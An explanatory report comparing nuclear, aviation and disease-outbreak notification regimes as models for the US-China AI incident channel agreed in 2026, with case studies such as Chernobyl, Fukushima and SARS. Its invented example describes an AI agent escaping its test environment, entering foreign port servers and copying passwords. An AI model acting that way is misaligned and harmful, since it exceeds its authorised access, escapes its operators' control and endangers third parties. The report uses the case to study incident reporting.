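# International incident notification regimes as models for AI incident sharing between governments

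## What an incident notification regime is, and what the United States and China have agreed on AI

An incident notification regime is a set of rules, agreed in advance, under which governments tell each other about dangerous events soon after they happen. States have built such regimes for hazards that cross borders or involve several countries. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to inform the countries that radiation may reach, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The International Health Regulations, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote in 2005, oblige governments to report to the WHO any event, such as a disease outbreak, that may become an international emergency. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) first adopted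 in 1951, the country where an aircraft crashes informs the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based.

AI has no worldwide incident notification regime. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel between them for AI incidents, meaning real-world events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. By early December they had published almost none of its terms. Older regimes in other fields have decades of practice behind them, and how quickly and honestly states have followed them is probably the best evidence of how an AI channel would fare.

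### What counts as a notification

A notification is a government's first official message to another government or an international body that an incident has happened. It is easy to confuse with three other things governments do after an accident.

A notification goes out before anyone is sure what caused an incident, because its purpose is to let the other side protect itself, whereas a safety investigation aims to establish the cause and may take months or years. A public statement is open to everyone and obliges nobody to reply. A company's blog post may reach a foreign ministry sooner than any diplomatic message, but it does not commit the company's government to anything, and the ministry has no agreed way to ask questions about it. In intelligence sharing, a government chooses whether and with whom to share what it has learned, often about somebody else, such as satellite images of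 a burning reactor abroad. Under a notification regime, a government reports trouble on its own side, to rivals as well as friends.

An incident notification regime needs a trigger, which is a written test for which incidents must be reported, and an expectation on both sides that a message will follow when an incident meets that test. A telephone link or shared mailbox alone is not a regime, because without a trigger each government decides case by case whether to use it.

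### From the event to the follow-up

Every notification follows the same sequence: the event, its detection, the operator's report to its government, the decision to notify, the message, the reply and the follow-up.

An event may begin long before anyone notices it. The operator of the plant, aircraft or computer system is usually the one who detects that something is wrong. The operator then reports to its own government, either because domestic law requires it or because reporting seems prudent. Officials compare the facts with the trigger for notification, and someone with the authority decides to notify. That person may delay for reasons such as missing facts or fear of panic, lost trade or embarrassment.

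A government sends the message through its point of contact, a named office that sends and receives notifications and can be reached at all hours. The message goes either over a direct line between the two governments or to a central body, such as the IAEA or the WHO, which passes it on. The receiving government at least confirms that the message arrived, and usually asks questions. Follow-up information is what the sender supplies later as it learns more.

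A failure at any step of the notification process stops or delays the steps after it. A government cannot report an incident that its operators have hidden from it, and a reliable communication line between two capitals is of little use if ministers take a week to decide whether to use it.

### Two measures: event-to-notice time and candour

Event-to-notice time runs from the start of an incident to the first official message to the other state. Candour is how complete and accurate that message is, judged against what the notifying state knew when it sent it. An invented case shows how to score both. It involves an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites) and its developer (the company or state body that builds and runs the agent).

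| Time | Invented case | Hours since the event began |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 02:00 | An agent under test at a developer in State A gets out of its test environment and starts logging in to servers at a port in State B | 0 |
| Monday 11:00 | The developer's engineers notice and shut the agent down | 9 |
| Monday 20:00 | The developer tells State A's government that the agent entered 40 servers and copied passwords | 18 |
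| Tuesday 14:00 | State A's government decides to notify | 36 |
| Tuesday 16:00 | State A's message reaches State B: an AI agent entered some servers at the port, and the developer has shut it down | 38 |
| Tuesday 19:00 | State B confirms receipt and asks whether the agent took any data | 41 |
| Friday 16:00 | State A answers that the agent copied passwords, and adds that a faulty network setting let it out | 110 |

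The event-to-notice time is 38 hours. Detection took 9 hours, the developer's report 9, the government's decision 18 and sending the message 2. The count starts at 02:00 on Monday because the port was exposed from that moment, whether or not anyone knew. Counting from when State A's government learned of the intrusion would give 20 hours, just over half the total. Legal deadlines often start at a later point like this, when a government becomes aware of an event or has finished assessing it, so a state can meet its deadline and still leave its neighbour uninformed for a long time.

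Candour is judged against what State A's government knew at 16:00 on Tuesday. It knew of the intrusion, the number of servers, the stolen passwords and the shutdown. Its message included the intrusion and the shutdown, was vague about the number of servers and left out the stolen passwords. State B most needed to know about the passwords, because the port could have changed them that afternoon. Three grades of candour are enough for most cases. Candour is full when the message contains the facts the sender has that the other side needs to protect itself. It is partial when the sender leaves some of them out, as State A did. It is misleading when the sender writes something it knows to be false, as State A would have done by writing that the agent had taken no data. The faulty network setting does not count against State A, because nobody in its government knew about it on Tuesday. If the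 engineers had known and kept quiet, that would be a failure in the developer's report and still would not count against State A.

Speed and candour can conflict when a government delays its message until it has more facts, but it can avoid this by sending what it knows and leaving the rest for the follow-up. A message on Monday evening with the four facts then available would have been both faster and more candid.

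Both measures have weaknesses. Outsiders can judge a government's candour only if they learn what it knew, which tends to emerge from later inquiries, leaks or archives, so a state that keeps its records closed may look more honest than it was. A government that never notifies has no event-to-notice time, so averages over reported incidents leave out the worst cases, which have to be counted separately.

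### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The agreement goes back to President Trump's state visit to China in May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had had "constructive exchanges" on AI, and Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing it (South China Morning Post, 2026).

According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States proposed on 20 September that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. The proposal came at a meeting in Manhattan between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Bessent presented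 it as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. Greer kept export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen that issue. Li confirmed that the two sides had discussed AI and called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive. Stanciuc notes that the Chinese side neither accepted nor described the American proposal.

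Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. On the evening of the 25th, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, at 23:29 Washington time, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own summary, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), about seven hours after that. The two governments' summaries do not quite match.

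| | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term the leaders "agreed to use" | "AI", with no mention of an agreed term |
| The talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

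The difference over the date is trivial, but the difference over the name could matter. The American text replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the label for "the applicable emerging technologies", and does not specify which technologies are applicable. If American officials came to read the new term as covering only the most powerful systems, an incident with an ordinary model would count in Beijing but not in Washington. The term is much more likely to be simply Trump's word for AI, in which case the two channels are the same. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, explains SI as what people commonly call AI. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to "AI-related incidents".

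Both summaries are also vaguer than the American proposal of 20 September, which had at least a rough trigger, the national security event. Neither summary includes that trigger or any other threshold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that some had compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would merit its use or what each side would send. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the working groups it created could help keep disputes from escalating.

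Bessent spoke about AI dialogue with China again on 10 November, at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on United States-China Relations in New York. *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted him as announcing that work on a new round of dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions. It also reported that the two governments were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI-related incidents. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that he hoped to build a risk-notification channel with China and exchange norms for testing models, and that he planned to discuss super intelligence with the Chinese side at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. More than six weeks after the state visit, the two sides were still working towards the channel.

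Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks contained this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more cautious, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The ministry said the two countries would prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention specific limits for military systems. Even in Bessent's version, the understanding restricts how armies use AI and does not require either government to report anything. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to draw up an "action plan" on strategic stability. It is not known whether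 the plan will cover AI incidents.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that both sides had formally confirmed the next round of dialogue for 27 November, with preparations running through the existing trade consultation mechanism. UDN counts the September round, led by He Lifeng and Bessent, as the first. On 24 November, a picture caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still gave only the month. In early December it remained unconfirmed whether the delegations had met on the 27th and, if so, what they had decided. Chinese-language reports from the days after that date may settle this.

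Military crisis communication is being handled separately. The Chinese foreign ministry text mentions, outside its eight numbered points, a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that the two armed forces were to conclude "as soon as possible". A working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. On 3 December the memorandum was still unfinished, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributed the slow progress to differing views within the US administration. The delay is a useful comparison for the AI channel because the two militaries have been meeting regularly and know what they want to prevent, yet ten weeks were not enough for them either. The same article reported that Trump and Xi were only days from their fourth meeting of the year, so the two sides had occasions to finish the work.

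### What the two governments have not published

Four things that a working regime needs were missing from the public record at the start of December.

- The trigger. Officials and official texts have so far offered "national security events", "SI incidents", "AI incidents" and "serious" incidents. The invented intrusion at the port would pass some of these tests and perhaps fail others. It is also unclear whether a government would report only the misconduct of its own side's systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) took Bessent to mean incidents involving the sender's own models, while other accounts of his speech leave room for a government that has suffered an attack to use the line as well.
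- The offices in charge. The Treasury Secretary and a vice premier lead the talks, but neither government has named a point of contact. As EconoTimes observed, the public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, so the reply and the follow-up are as undefined as the message.
- The deadline. Bessent's "promptly" is the only indication of speed, and it fixes neither a number of hours nor the moment from which to count them.
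- The duties of companies. Private developers run many of the most capable AI systems, and a government can pass on only what it learns from them. Neither summary mentions developers. Before the September talks, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the American side intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, but no such commitment has appeared. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, wants the next round to take up what developers must do before they release a system. A duty of that kind might prevent some incidents, but it would not oblige a developer to tell its government about the ones that happen anyway.

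## How states report nuclear accidents to each other

On 26 April 1986 an explosion wrecked a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government kept the accident from its neighbours for almost three days. In response, the member states of the IAEA adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and governments have now had forty years to use it. The convention has a written trigger for notifications and named offices to handle them, both of which the US-China channel still lacked in December 2026. It covers accidents at private companies but leaves each government to make its own companies report. It sets no deadline in hours.

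### Chernobyl

Soviet officials later said the Chernobyl accident began at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday 26 April, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. News of it spread quickly inside the Soviet state. The National Security Archive's *Urgent Report* (1986), an energy ministry document dated the same day, described the explosion, the partial collapse of the roof and walls, and a fire that was out by 3:30. The security service in Kiev also sent Moscow a message that day marked "secret" and "urgent" (Wilson Center, *Report from KGB's Governance of The Ukrainian Soviet Socialist Republic*, 1986).

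On Sunday rain fell over parts of Sweden while the wind blew from the south-east. According to the Kyiv Post, the operations manager at Forsmark, a nuclear power plant about 150 kilometres north of Stockholm, learned at half past seven on Monday morning that radiation detectors had reacted to an employee's shoes. Nobody could find the source, so the managers had to suspect their own plant. After about an hour they raised the alert level and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, puts the number at about 600.

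The missing message had other consequences for Sweden. According to a log of that day from Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, Forsmark prepared to shut down one of its reactors at two hours' notice, an oil-fired station was ordered to stand ready, and power sales to Norway were cut by 500 megawatts. At 15:00 every other Nordic nuclear plant was asked to take measurements.

Swedish experts identified the source themselves. A researcher at the national defence research institute, who usually monitored nuclear weapons tests, concluded that the material came from a power plant. Christer Persson had calculated where the contaminated air came from, and together the two findings pointed to the south-western Soviet Union. The Swedish embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened there, and they denied it, as the Kyiv Post recounts. The denial made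 Persson doubt his calculation and worry that he had helped cause a political crisis.

According to Time, the denials went on for six hours. Then a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement from the Council of Ministers.

| Moscow time | Event | Time since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 26 April, 01:23 | Explosion | 0 |
| Sunday 27 April, early afternoon | Mass evacuation begins | about 36 hours |
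| Monday 28 April, 09:30 (07:30 in Sweden) | Alarm at Forsmark | about 56 hours |
| Monday 28 April, 21:00 | Statement on Moscow television | 67 hours 37 minutes |

The Soviet Union took at least 67 hours 37 minutes to give notice of the accident, including 11 and a half hours after the alarm at Forsmark. Even that figure makes the Soviet response look better than it was, because it counts a public television broadcast as notice, although Sweden had asked directly through its embassy.

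The broadcast also lacked detail. The text from the Soviet news agency TASS, as carried by UPI (1986), mentioned an accident, a damaged reactor, aid to "those affected" and a government commission. It did not give the time of the accident or mention radiation, the two facts that Sweden, Finland and Norway most needed. Western diplomats had to guess at the death toll from the phrasing. Twelve hours later, according to the Wilson Center, 27,500 people had left the town of Pripyat, hospitals in Ukraine held 270 people with possible radiation sickness, and another 144 patients had been flown to Moscow. On the scale of candour, the broadcast was partial. The Soviet government's denials to Sweden were misleading, whatever the individual officials who answered the embassy had heard.

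At a press conference on 6 May, Soviet officials blamed local experts for misjudging the severity of the accident and called the Monday evening announcement "timely" without explaining the delay. The energy ministry's first report gives this excuse some support, since it described the fire as out within about two hours and staff as cooling the reactor. Misjudgement might explain the silence on Saturday, but not a denial on Monday, a day after the authorities had evacuated a town.

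### What the Convention requires

The IAEA's General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at a special session in Vienna on 26 September 1986, together with a second convention on emergency assistance. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, and most countries with working nuclear power plants promised to observe the notification rules until they took legal effect on 27 October. The Convention has 136 parties, four of which are international organisations (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). Kyrgyzstan acceded in September 2025 (Dutch government Treaty Database, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*).

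The text, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), is short, and the Chinese, English and Russian versions are among six with equal force. Article 1 contains the trigger. An accident must meet all of these conditions:

- It involves a facility or activity on a fixed list, belonging to the state itself or to a person or company under its jurisdiction or control. The list covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel or waste, radioisotopes in farming, industry, medicine and related research, and radioisotopes that power space objects.
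- Radioactive material escapes, or is likely to.
- The material has crossed an international border, or may do so.
- The release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

The words "likely", "may" and "could" mean that a government need not wait until radiation is detected abroad before it notifies. But the Convention does not define "radiological safety significance" by a radiation dose, a concentration in air or a level on an accident scale, and the government of the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it qualifies. A numerical threshold would help other governments check that judgment, although operators rarely know in the first hours how much material has escaped. The trigger also depends entirely on effects abroad, so an explosion that kills plant workers and contaminates a nearby town falls outside it if nothing significant can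 cross a border.

Once an accident meets the trigger, Article 2 requires the state to report it in two stages. The state must first notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It must then "promptly" supply whatever information would help those states limit the radiation risk. This lets a government send the first message before it understands the cause. Under Article 4, the IAEA forwards the first message to all parties, its member states and any other state at risk, and gives the later details to those that ask.

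Article 5 lists the details a state must report, including the facility, the assumed or established cause, the likely course of the accident, the quantity, composition and height of the release, the weather and water conditions that will carry it, monitoring results, and the protective measures the state has taken or plans. The state has to give only the information "as then available" to it, but must update it at suitable intervals. This is close to a test of whether the state is candid about what it knows. Designers of an AI incident message would need to decide how much of this list applies.

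Under a clause at the end of Article 5, recipients may freely use the details sent in the second stage unless the sender supplied them in confidence. A government can therefore restrict what others do with its data on the reactor, but the Convention gives it no similar right over the fact that an accident has happened.

Article 6 requires a state that is supplying information about an accident to respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable", to an affected state's requests for more information or for consultations. The duty falls only on a state that has begun to supply information, so a government can avoid it by keeping silent. Article 6 would therefore not have covered Sweden's situation on the morning of 28 April 1986, when there was contamination on the ground but no message from anyone.

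Under Article 7, every party must tell the IAEA and the other parties which authorities are responsible and which point of contact sends and receives messages. These points of contact, and one at the IAEA, must be available continuously. This is probably the most practical article in the Convention, because it means states already know whom to call when an accident happens.

The Convention sets no penalty for a late or missing notification. Parties that disagree about its meaning must negotiate, and after a year either side can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Article 11 lets a state opt out of that procedure when it joins, as Algeria did, according to the declarations in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

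### Weapons accidents

The Article 1 list omits nuclear weapons, and many governments objected to this in 1986. Article 3 addressed the objection by providing that states "may" report accidents that fall outside Article 1. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) declared that they would voluntarily report accidents involving nuclear weapons and weapons tests.

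In a note of 24 November 1986, the Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) affirmed that China would voluntarily report accidents outside Article 1 that "might produce transboundary radiological effects". The wording is broad in that it covers possible cross-border effects, whether or not they are significant for safety. The commitment is also loose, because it is voluntary and the note does not mention weapons.

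The phrase "any nuclear reactor wherever located" has no exception for military reactors, so on a plain reading it covers a reactor in a submarine.

### How the IAEA handles a message

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna carries out the agency's duties under the Convention. According to IAEA (2011), a report by its Director General on the response to Fukushima, on-call officers receive messages around the clock in normal times. The officers include an emergency response manager and specialists in reactors, radiation safety, nuclear security and external events such as earthquakes. The manager decides whether to raise the centre to a basic or a full response, in which staff work in shifts day and night.

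A national point of contact sends the IAEA centre a message under the code word EMERCON. The centre authenticates the message by confirming that it came from an official contact, then verifies it by checking that the contents are clear, consistent and properly understood. Next it publishes the message on a secure website and sends it out by fax. In 2011 only official contacts, diplomatic missions in Vienna and relevant international organisations could open the site, which the IAEA has since replaced with a newer platform. The centre also offers to help the country concerned, and can ask regional weather centres to calculate where a release would travel over the following 72 hours.

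An operations manual sets out the detailed procedures. The IAEA keeps the manual's contact list private so that outside callers do not block the lines in an emergency. The manual is guidance that countries can build their own arrangements on, so any timing it recommends has less force than the Convention, which specifies speed only as "forthwith" and "promptly".

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and then a tsunami struck the north-east coast of Japan and cut the power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Together, the IAEA's log and the plant operator's reports to Japanese officials give an unusually precise record of that day.

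| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 05:46 | Earthquake | 0 |
| 06:42 | The operator reports a loss of power at Fukushima Daiichi to officials in Japan; in Vienna, an IAEA specialist alerts the emergency manager to the earthquake | 56 minutes |
| 07:21 | The IAEA makes first contact with Japan's nuclear regulator | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 07:45 | The operator reports that it cannot inject cooling water | 1 hour 59 minutes |
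| 08:45 | The IAEA receives a Japanese message that mentions only another plant, Onagawa | 2 hours 59 minutes |
| 09:39 | The IAEA asks weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi | 3 hours 53 minutes |
| 09:45 | The IAEA receives a Japanese message that names Fukushima Daiichi | 3 hours 59 minutes |

Japan's notice naming the stricken plant came just under four hours after the event and 3 hours 3 minutes after the operator's first report to officials. At Chernobyl, the delay from event to notice was more than 67 hours. The log is inconsistent about Japan's first message, recording that the IAEA published "message no. 1" at 08:06 but received the first message at 08:45. If the earlier time is right, Japan sent its first formal message within 2 hours 20 minutes of the event, but the message naming the plant still came at 09:45.

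By then the IAEA had been seeking information for more than two hours, and it knew more than a central body that only waited for messages would have. Its seismic safety centre had raised the alarm, its staff had initiated contact with the regulator, and it had requested a model of a release from Fukushima Daiichi six minutes before Japan named the plant.

The message about Onagawa was incomplete at best, because Japanese officials had known for two hours that Fukushima Daiichi had lost power. Confusion after a huge earthquake is a more likely reason than concealment. By early June, Japan had sent more than 950 messages. Still, the IAEA's Director General flew to Tokyo six days after the earthquake to press for "the highest level of transparency", and the agency posted liaison officers there to improve communication with the regulator.

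Other governments also waited for information. One asked the IAEA about the safety of Japan's reactors at 08:56 on the first day, and the IAEA sent its first answers to such requests at 15:00. Its regular status reports did not include radiation levels on and off the site until 16 March. The first monitoring data that another country sent through official channels arrived on 22 March, eleven days after the earthquake, although 37 countries eventually sent some.

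In a footnote, the IAEA report describes Japan's information as provided in accordance with Article 3. Japan's notification of the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl therefore counted as voluntary under the Convention, not as required by Article 2. Japan did not invoke the assistance convention either. *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, a news report from June 2011, described an expert mission's criticism that Tokyo had never implemented "the convention". The news report mentions rules for states that may need help, which fits the assistance convention better than the one on notification.

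### The ruthenium cloud and the Nyonoksa explosion

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. The other substances that a damaged reactor releases were missing, which suggested that the source was a plant that processes spent fuel or makes radiation sources. France's radiation safety institute calculated that the release had probably happened in the last week of September, somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex in the southern Urals. In November, Russia's weather service confirmed high readings near Mayak from late September, but Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, denied an accident at any of its plants. No government has accepted responsibility, so one of the regime's clearest failures has no recorded time from event to notice.

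On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed several people at a Russian navy test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. The defence ministry said that a liquid-fuelled engine was involved and that radiation levels were normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice of a brief rise in radiation, then took it down. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom acknowledged that five of its staff had died while working on an "isotope power source". The United States later said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

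How the law applies depends on which account is correct. An isotope source in a missile engine is hard to fit under the Article 1 list, which covers isotopes for peaceful uses and in space objects. A missile's reactor would fall under "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and the question would then be whether the release could have mattered to another country. By describing an isotope source, Rosatom put the accident outside the mandatory rules, intentionally or not.

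### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022, after fighting that set fire to a training building. Within hours, Ukraine's regulator told the IAEA that radiation levels had not changed. Ukraine had an interest in reporting the attack even though it had released no radioactive material, because each message also drew attention to what Russia had done.

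Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant created a problem that the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not address. Article 1 places the duty to notify on the state that owns the facility or has jurisdiction or control over its operator. Ukraine owns the plant, Russia controls it, and each rejects the other's authority there. If radiation escaped, both could claim the right to notify, or each could leave the job to the other. The IAEA has partly worked around this problem by keeping staff at the plant since September 2022 and publishing regular updates. Their access depends on the occupying forces, but the IAEA does not have to rely on either government's account alone.

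### Is silence lawful?

No government is publicly known to have reported an accident under the mandatory terms of Article 2. Outsiders cannot be certain, because they have no access to the IAEA's message system, but the classification of Fukushima under Article 3 suggests that governments have had little need or desire to use Article 2.

The Convention requires states to report only accidents that meet the Article 1 trigger. Reporting any other accident is optional under Article 3, which gives a government that stays silent a serious legal defence. The ruthenium over Europe was far below harmful levels, as national authorities said at the time. Even if Russia had accepted that the material came from Mayak, it could have argued that the release had no radiological safety significance for another state and so did not have to be reported.

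This defence is weakest on timing. The duty to notify depends on what a release *may* do, and the people who must judge that do not yet know which way the wind will carry it. Harmless readings in Europe a week later do not prove that the risk was negligible when the material escaped. A release arguably also has safety significance if it forces neighbouring states to test air and food and reassure the public, as Sweden had to in 1986. The Convention does not settle the point, and no court has ruled on it.

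States can also have legal duties that no treaty imposes. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned ships about mines in its waters, although no treaty in force between the parties required it to. How far that principle extends to a minor radioactive release is open to debate. A government can cite the lack of a treaty duty to defend its silence, but not to defend denying a known release when a neighbour asks.

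### What the Convention changed, and what better detection changed

Detection was already forcing states to disclose accidents before the Convention existed. The Soviet Union stayed silent about Chernobyl for more than two days, then announced the accident on the day Swedish instruments picked up its fallout. Comparing the Soviet response in 1986 with Japan's in 2011 therefore overstates the Convention's effect. Japan had an open press, seismometers worldwide registered the earthquake, and the tsunami was on live television, so Tokyo would almost certainly have told other governments about Fukushima without any treaty.

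The news travelled through the channel the Convention had set up. The IAEA knew which office to call, Japan's messages arrived in a form that the centre could check and publish, and every party received them. Sweden had no such channel in 1986, and its embassy got a denial. The IAEA's report also shows that the first messages were slow and incomplete even though the channel worked.

Monitoring has meanwhile become much denser. Many countries run their own air-sampling stations, and the organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty has a worldwide network of radionuclide stations, whose data it shared with the IAEA during the Fukushima accident. The IAEA now also has an international system for sharing radiation measurements. Analysts use the mix of radioactive substances to infer what kind of facility released them, and wind records to infer where. Swedish experts located the Chernobyl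 accident this way in a day, and French experts narrowed down the source of the ruthenium release in about five weeks. An AI incident leaves no plume to trace, so outsiders would need other evidence.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was drafted with the expectation that some states would not join, and Article 8 offers a modest remedy. If a member country without nuclear activities borders a non-member with a nuclear programme, the IAEA must, on request, look into setting up a radiation monitoring system for the member country.

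Detection still depends partly on governments because the monitoring stations are on their territory. In the days after the Nyonoksa explosion, several Russian stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data. When asked about the gap, a Russian deputy foreign minister pointed out that sending the data was voluntary.

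## How states report disease outbreaks to the WHO

The rules on disease outbreaks leave governments less discretion than the nuclear convention does. The International Health Regulations (IHR) of 2005 set a four-question test for which events governments must report and a 24-hour deadline for reporting them. They also allow the WHO to act on information from sources other than the government concerned. The IHR have 197 parties, and outbreaks are common enough that researchers have measured delays across hundreds of them.

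### SARS under the older rules

Until June 2007, the 1969 regulations required governments to report only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not have to report a new disease, however dangerous it was. SARS, a severe lung infection caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in late 2002.

On 10 February 2003 the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong in a week. The next day China's health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to the WHO, and it later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November 2002, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global*. The event-to-notice time was therefore 87 days. In late February an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed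 the virus to residents and international travellers. The disease, SARS, eventually reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated 30 to 100 billion dollars.

Part of the delay arose inside China. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, Chinese rules treated an outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it, which discouraged local officials from warning each other or foreigners. China remained secretive after its first report. A WHO team that arrived in Beijing in March had to wait until early April for permission to visit Guangdong. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that Beijing's military hospitals were treating far more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April officials raised the capital's count from a few dozen cases to 339, and the health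 minister and the mayor lost their posts. Military hospitals did not report to the health ministry, so it is hard to say how much the minister knew, but the Chinese state as a whole had the figures and gave out false ones.

SARS was not one of the three diseases that states had to report under the International Health Regulations, so China had not broken any reporting duty under them. The WHO's member states rewrote the Regulations in 2005 to close that gap.

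### The focal point and the four questions

The revised Regulations cover events of any origin, including chemical and radioactive ones. Each party has a National IHR Focal Point, which sends urgent messages to a counterpart at the WHO. The current text, reproduced in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), also makes the Focal Point responsible for gathering information from hospitals, border posts and other government departments. If an event involves radiation, the WHO must immediately inform the IAEA.

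Officials use Annex 2, which the Regulations call the "decision instrument", to decide whether to notify the WHO. A government must report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio from a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For any other event, officials answer four questions and must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes, according to *Global Public Health Security*. Annex 2 lists examples under each question to help officials decide.

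The COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan can serve as a test case for outbreak reporting. On 31 December 2019 the city's health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. Many of the patients had links to one seafood market, and the commission had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people.

| Question | What officials weigh | Wuhan on 31 December 2019 |
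|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Number of cases and deaths, potential for high impact, need for outside help | Yes: a quarter of the known patients were seriously ill |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Unknown cause, unusual severity, unusual place or season | Yes: doctors could not identify the cause |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Links to cases abroad, travel and trade from the affected area | Uncertain: no proof of spread between people, but the city had an international airport |
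| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Whether similar events have led to restrictions before | Probably yes: during SARS the WHO had advised travellers to avoid Guangdong |

The first two answers were enough to require China to notify the WHO, despite the uncertainty over spread. On 30 December, doctors in Wuhan were also sharing a laboratory report that named SARS. If that result had been correct, China would have had to report even a single case.

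Eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers to Annex 2's four questions lead to a notification, which tilts the test towards reporting. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) found that Annex 2 caught about 96% of the emerging-disease events that deserved a report, but its specificity was only 38%, so it also flagged most of the events that did not. They considered this tolerable as long as governments sent few notifications, and suggested stricter definitions of "serious" and "unusual". Anyone who adapts the four questions to AI incidents will face the same trade-off between missed events and false alarms.

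The fourth question requires officials to predict how other governments will react, and a likely travel ban counts as a reason to notify. Fear of a travel ban is also one of the strongest reasons not to notify, so Annex 2 often obliges governments to report the outbreaks they least want to report.

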